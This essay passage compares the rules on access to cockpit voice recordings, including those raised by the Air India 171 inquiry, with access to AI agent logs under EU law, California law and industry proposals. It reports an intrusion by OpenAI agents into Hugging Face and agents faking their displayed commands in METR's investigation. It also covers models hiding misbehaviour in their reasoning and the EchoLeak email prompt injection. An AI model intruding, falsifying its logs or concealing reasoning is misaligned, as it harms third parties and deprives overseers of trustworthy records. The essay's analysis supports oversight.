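Yet the same committee recommended image and audio recorders for all helicopters in commuter and charter service. Read literally, this contradicts its position on charter operators, perhaps because the committee had split into working groups, one of them for helicopters. The helicopter recommendations were more cautious about aircraft that already carry both a voice and a data recorder, where a camera adds less. Many small helicopters have neither, so a single unit with a camera can supply sound, instrument readings and pictures. Their pilots are also less likely to belong to a union that would object.

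Robinson, an American helicopter manufacturer, introduced cockpit recorders in 2021, and one filmed the break-up of an R66 in turbulence over New South Wales. For decades investigators had been unable to establish how such accidents unfolded, and people disagreed about whether to blame the helicopter's design or the pilots. Using the video and flight data, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau concluded in June 2025 that both had contributed. Robinson had already changed the design to make these accidents less likely, and after the findings it began revising its guidance to pilots.

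This is good evidence against ALPA's claim that image recorders "will not improve safety", but weaker evidence for putting them in airliners, which already carry detailed data recorders. Robinson's answer to the privacy problem is to require buyers to let it use the recordings for safety, and its chief executive, David Smith, accepts responsibility for keeping the data anonymous and ensuring it isn't used for punishment. That would not satisfy a union, because a pilot who works for the buyer may have had no say in the agreement.

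### Air India flight 171

On June 12, 2025, an Air India Boeing 787 crashed moments after leaving Ahmedabad for London, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. In a preliminary report a month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau wrote that both engines' fuel switches had moved from run to cutoff seconds after take-off. It also wrote that one pilot asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. The bureau paraphrased this exchange instead of quoting it, and did not identify which pilot said what.

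Those two sentences set off theories of pilot suicide, according to AFP's *Pilots demand answers ahead of Air India crash anniversary* (2026). Others took the denial as evidence that neither pilot had acted deliberately. The Indian Commercial Pilots' Association condemned the "reckless and unfounded insinuation of pilot suicide".

In this case the damage came from a fragment of the recording, though unions usually complain that too much gets out. A transcript of the whole take-off, with speakers and times marked, might have strengthened or weakened the suspicion, but it would have given readers something to judge by. The Federation of Indian Pilots, which has more than 5,000 members, wants the bureau to publish its full investigation report. Its president, Charanvir Randhawa, called the investigators "not transparent at all".

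Cockpit video would probably have shown whether someone moved the switches by hand and, if so, from which seat. The screen capture and extra flight data that the FAA's committee prefers would have shown only that the switches had changed position, which investigators already knew. The federation has asked for further work to rule out an electrical failure. If the pilots never touched the switches, video would have been the quickest way to clear them.

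The captain's 91-year-old father, Pushkaraj Sabharwal, has asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation under its supervision. He and an Indian campaign group, the Safety Matters Foundation, argue that nobody can trust the findings without independent access to the cockpit recording. The investigators are refusing wider access, citing confidentiality.

In July 2026 the bureau told the court that Indian law imposes an "absolute statutory prohibition" on giving cockpit recordings to any outside committee or to the public, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). On outside committees, this seems stricter than Annex 13, which applies a balancing test. American practice is a middle course. The NTSB's transcription group includes a union representative, so someone the pilots trust hears the recording without it being released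 to the public.

The bureau had already prepared a transcript and carried out a "psychological autopsy", a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind, according to CNA's *Air India crash probe enters final stages after cockpit recorder, psychology reviews* (2026). The bureau's court filing did not name the person. Investigators could hardly ignore the possibility of a deliberate act, but reporting the autopsy without giving its results or naming its subject invited more speculation.

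At a hearing on July 28, the government promised to file the draft final report in a sealed cover in the first week of October and said the pilots' federation could send its views to the bureau, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). IANS's *Pilots' body seeks role in review of Air India AI171 crash report* (2026) reports that the federation wrote to the aviation minister in late September, saying it had learned of plans for an independent committee to examine the draft and asking for a seat on it.

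On November 18 the government's lawyer told the court that the investigation was in its final stage and asked for another two to three weeks to follow international protocols. These are probably the protocols of Annex 13, under which the investigating country sends its draft report to the other countries involved and gives them time to comment. The judges agreed to the extension. The petitioners' lawyer said that the final report was still not public (Mohanty, 2026, *'Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages': Centre tells SC*). Neither this article nor Business Standard's *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt* (2026) mentions the court receiving the draft promised for October.

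A final report normally corrects a misleading preliminary one, but agencies do not always publish one. In November 2026, an executive of IATA, the airlines' trade association, said that agencies publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under international rules (Lampert, 2026, *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*). For the other half, whatever investigators released early about a crew may remain the only official account.

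## What the aviation rules suggest about access to AI logs

An AI log is a stored record of an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions. It also includes the reasoning the model wrote out before acting, if the operator keeps it. Logs matter most for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser or a company's database. After an agent causes damage, the log may be the only account of what it did, and it may also contain private information that people typed. Researchers have compared such records with aircraft recorders since at least 2017, but they mostly had in mind the flight data recorder. That device records no voices, so they had little reason to consider the rules that protect cockpit audio.

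### Proposals for an AI flight recorder

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka argued in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that robots and autonomous systems should continuously record their sensor readings and relevant internal states. They considered such a record critical to finding out why a robot had caused an accident. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022), Winfield, van Maris and colleagues drafted an open standard for a device or software module that would store a robot's sensor data, movements and control decisions.

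Winfield and Jirotka wanted a robot's record to help establish accountability and responsibility. Pilots' unions have resisted this use of cockpit recordings for decades. It is easier to accept for a robot, which can't lose its job, but the record could seriously harm the company that built the robot, and a robot in someone's home also records the household.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applied the idea to agents built on language models. One of its examples is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. The public advisories described what happened, but without the log, outsiders could not tell whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from its user's requests or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. Those two faults would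 probably need different fixes.

Early flight data showed investigators an aircraft's path but not why the crew had flown it. In an agent's log, the model's written reasoning can help explain its actions, as cockpit conversation helps explain a crew's. This evidence is imperfect because, as Ezell and colleagues acknowledge, the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the actions.

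Ezell and colleagues' recommendations on access resemble the cockpit rules. Incident reports would include a redacted log, while developers and deployers (the companies that put a model to use) would keep the complete one and give it to investigators on request. The NTSB similarly publishes the relevant words from a recording and lets a few people hear all of it. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since the aviation practice they describe is a scheme for classifying human error rather than a rule about recordings. Their plan also depends on investigators whom companies will answer to, and most AI incidents have none.

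Other proposals that draw on aviation call for incident reporting. Murdick and Vogel (2025), in *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation*, called for a "flight data recorder" for AI, by which they meant a system that would make reporting mandatory for high-risk incidents and otherwise voluntary and confidential. The Federation of American Scientists proposed a voluntary reporting hub inspired partly by the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots confidentially tell NASA about mistakes and near misses. Reports can protect privacy better than logs because the writer chooses what to include and can leave out names, whereas a log contains whatever passed through the system.

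The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which an industry alliance proposed in August 2026, combines the two. Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites NASA's system as a model. Under the draft, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would send SAFE a confidential report within four business days of certain incidents, such as an agent breaking into another company's system. They would also preserve the prompts, the agent's actions and the permissions it held. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia executive, told Axios that the harness, which is the software that surrounds an AI model and can see everything the agent does, "is the flight recorder". He wanted cybersecurity experts to have access to it after an accident.

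Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, criticised the draft in an article for CircleID, *Safe for Whom?*. He had once reported himself to NASA for clipping controlled airspace without clearance, after another radio call blocked part of his instructions. He trusted NASA because it was neither the regulator nor an employer and it protected his identity. Filing promptly also gave him limited immunity. SAFE has no equivalent of NASA, because its members would run it, with governments as observers. Accascina wants the reports kept confidential and the lessons published, and he does not want the company involved to decide alone what is safe to publish.

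SAFE also gives companies no legal protection for what they disclose. A reader replied to Accascina that lawmakers would be reluctant to give AI companies the immunity that pilots get. That reluctance would be reasonable, because NASA's system protects an individual who reports an inadvertent mistake, whereas the same immunity for a company could excuse the party best placed to prevent the next incident.

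### Who can see AI logs now

The companies that run AI systems set most of the rules for their logs themselves. According to Ezell and colleagues, in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default, which is like flying without a recorder. Ezell and colleagues suggest restricting who qualifies for these agreements, and keeping logs longer when agents do riskier work such as making purchases.

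The EU's AI Act will require logs for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor the system's operation. It lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, so a provider could probably comply without storing a model's reasoning. Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, and appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping* gives the same minimum for deployers under Article 26.

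None of these logging duties applies yet. An amendment of July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 73, on reporting serious incidents to the authorities, has formally applied since August 2, 2026. It also forbids providers to alter the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes until they have told the authorities. But it applies to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems have been postponed too, so it probably has little effect for now. The Commission had not yet published its final guidance on Article 73 when Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the changes in 2026.

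The EU's 2026 amendment also strengthens the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. For most AI systems built by the developer of the underlying model, the Office can inspect premises, copy records, order a company to keep data, and impose fines. It may use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation". This resembles aviation's limits on use, but the regulation's purposes include punishing companies that break it. The Office therefore combines roles that US aviation law divides between the NTSB and the FAA.

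Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2025, requires the authorities to keep what they obtain confidential and expressly protects trade secrets and source code. People whose words appear in a log must rely mainly on data protection law. The public will learn of a fine from a published decision that names the company, but will not see the log.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced AI models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It does not give anyone custody of the underlying logs. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027.

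American courts have gone further. In the copyright case that the New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company in May 2025 to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. In November, Wang ordered it to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had suggested a sample of that size but wanted to search it and produce only the relevant conversations, arguing that almost all of the sample had nothing to do with the case. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

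The judges relied on the relevance of the sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order already in place, as in ordinary discovery. ChatGPT users had nothing like the fair-trial test that protects cockpit audio, although most of them had no connection with the dispute. Their conversations were de-identified, which would do little for a pilot whose voice colleagues recognise. But even without a name, the details of a conversation can still identify someone.

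METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the closest thing so far to an accident investigator examining an AI developer's logs. METR evaluates AI systems independently of the companies that make them. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 agent transcripts that included the models' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Most of the transcripts were extremely long, so the investigators inspected only a few excerpts by hand and left much of the analysis to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in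 the attack. METR warned that they were often unreliable and had probably made errors that nobody caught.

OpenAI decided which dates were in scope and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by looking for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI supplied a much larger set, found with a simple search. The investigators then substantially expanded and revised their report, which shows how much it had depended on who chose the records.

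OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. To protect its intellectual property, it allowed 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR wrote that, apart from redactions it had flagged, nothing important to its conclusions was missing. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It stood by its findings but admitted that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some editing decisions.

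A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* asked for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence". According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already said that a thorough investigation requires running the models, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. At OpenAI it got most of the transcripts and the interviews. That is a lot of access for a voluntary arrangement, but OpenAI could have refused, which an airline cannot do when the NTSB investigates.

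### An agent that cancels the wrong bookings

Suppose a travel company uses an agent, built on another firm's model, to rebook customers after disruptions. One night the agent cancels 4,000 valid bookings. Its log includes a customer's message saying that she is flying to a clinic for cancer treatment, a supervisor's instruction to clear the queue by morning without asking for confirmation, and reasoning in which the model treated an ambiguous booking code as a cancellation. The AI Act's logging rules would probably not cover this agent even after 2027, because booking travel is not on the high-risk list. The following thought experiment applies the cockpit rules to the log, which none of the sources above proposes.

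An investigator modelled on the NTSB would take custody of the full log. A small group, with members from both companies and a staff representative, would read it under a non-disclosure agreement. The supervisor could not join. The group would first write down what the log contains, without interpreting it, and the investigator would then decide what to cut. Meanwhile, the travel company could correct the booking code, as long as its representative did not repeat what anyone had written.

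If the aviation rule were copied literally, the regulator could read the log to understand the failure but could not use it to fine anyone. That might protect both companies as well as the supervisor. In aviation, the rule removes a threat that would give pilots a reason to resist the recorder. A company that already stores logs for its own purposes doesn't need that reassurance, so the argument for sparing it a fine is much weaker.

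Investigators would publish the supervisor's instruction and the relevant part of the model's reasoning, but leave out the customer's illness because it has no bearing on the cause. They would also have to check that nobody could reconstruct what they withheld from what they published, as people did with the UPS spectrogram.

If the customer missed her treatment and sued, a judge would read the log privately and release more of it only if she could not get a fair trial with the published parts alone. She would probably receive the instruction, the reasoning and her own messages under a protective order, but she would have little claim to the other customers' conversations. The ChatGPT orders gave the publishers much more than she would receive.

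US aviation law would not keep the log from a prosecutor. Annex 13 would, unless the prosecutor passed the balancing test.

The cockpit rules help least against the employer. An airline that wants to discipline a pilot over a recording must at least wait until the NTSB returns it. The travel company would have had the log from the start and could dismiss the supervisor before an investigator arrived. Copying the US rules would therefore reproduce the gap that pilots complain about most and make it worse.

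### How far the comparison holds

Pilots have a union that can negotiate with airlines, comment on rules and send a representative to listen to recordings with investigators. The people whose conversations appear in AI logs are often customers who have never met and have nobody to represent them. In the ChatGPT dispute, OpenAI argued for its users' privacy, but it was also the defendant and had its own reasons for disclosing less. An independent privacy advocate could take the union's place in an investigation, although a government appointee would not have the same duty to users that a union has to its members.

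Much of what customers say has nothing to do with the failure, so their words are often easier to remove than pilots' words. But if a user tricked the agent into doing harm, that user's messages are the most important evidence, and privacy is a poor reason to withhold them from an investigator.

A bigger difference is who holds the records. The NTSB takes the recorder away from an airline that may be at fault, but an AI developer or deployer usually keeps its logs throughout the investigation. SAFE's draft and the AI Office's retention orders would both create a duty to preserve those logs. That duty helps, but it does not let an outsider check whether the company has handed over everything.

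The agents may also have altered the record. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had misrepresented their commands or the results, for example by showing one command while running another. The cases it found were small tests, and it could not rule out other cases. A flight crew cannot make a voice recorder play back a different conversation, although it can let the recorder overwrite its audio. A reliable record of an AI agent's actions would therefore require a copy that the agent cannot access.

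AI companies also use logs every day to find bugs, abuse and intrusions, and reserving logs for accident investigators would make those problems harder to catch. Airlines' routine study of flight data is a better model for this work than the cockpit voice recorder. Airlines often remove pilots' identities from the data and study it under agreements with the unions. AI companies could similarly allow everyday technical uses while restricting who may read whole conversations or use them against the people who wrote them.

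Keeping cockpit audio secret mainly protects people, and the public docket still shows what the airline did wrong. A company that withholds AI logs can cite both its users' privacy and its own trade secrets. OpenAI's limit on quoting the models' reasoning protected the company, since a model's reasoning is not in itself anyone's private conversation. One way to apply the aviation precedent, though no source here suggests it, is to ask whose interest each deletion serves. In the travel example, privacy justifies removing the customer's diagnosis and could justify removing the supervisor's name, but it does not justify removing the instruction to skip confirmations.

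Pilots' argument about self-censorship also applies to AI models, where the evidence for it is stronger. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments by Baker and colleagues in which strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning, such as penalties for reasoning about cheating, could lead the model to hide its misbehaviour. A developer that wants informative logs therefore has a reason not to train on the reasoning in them, whether or not models have interests to protect. According to METR, OpenAI tries to avoid such training. The agents that researched how to fake their recorded commands showed little sign of trying to disguise their reasoning. METR thought the training policy might be one reason, but was not sure.
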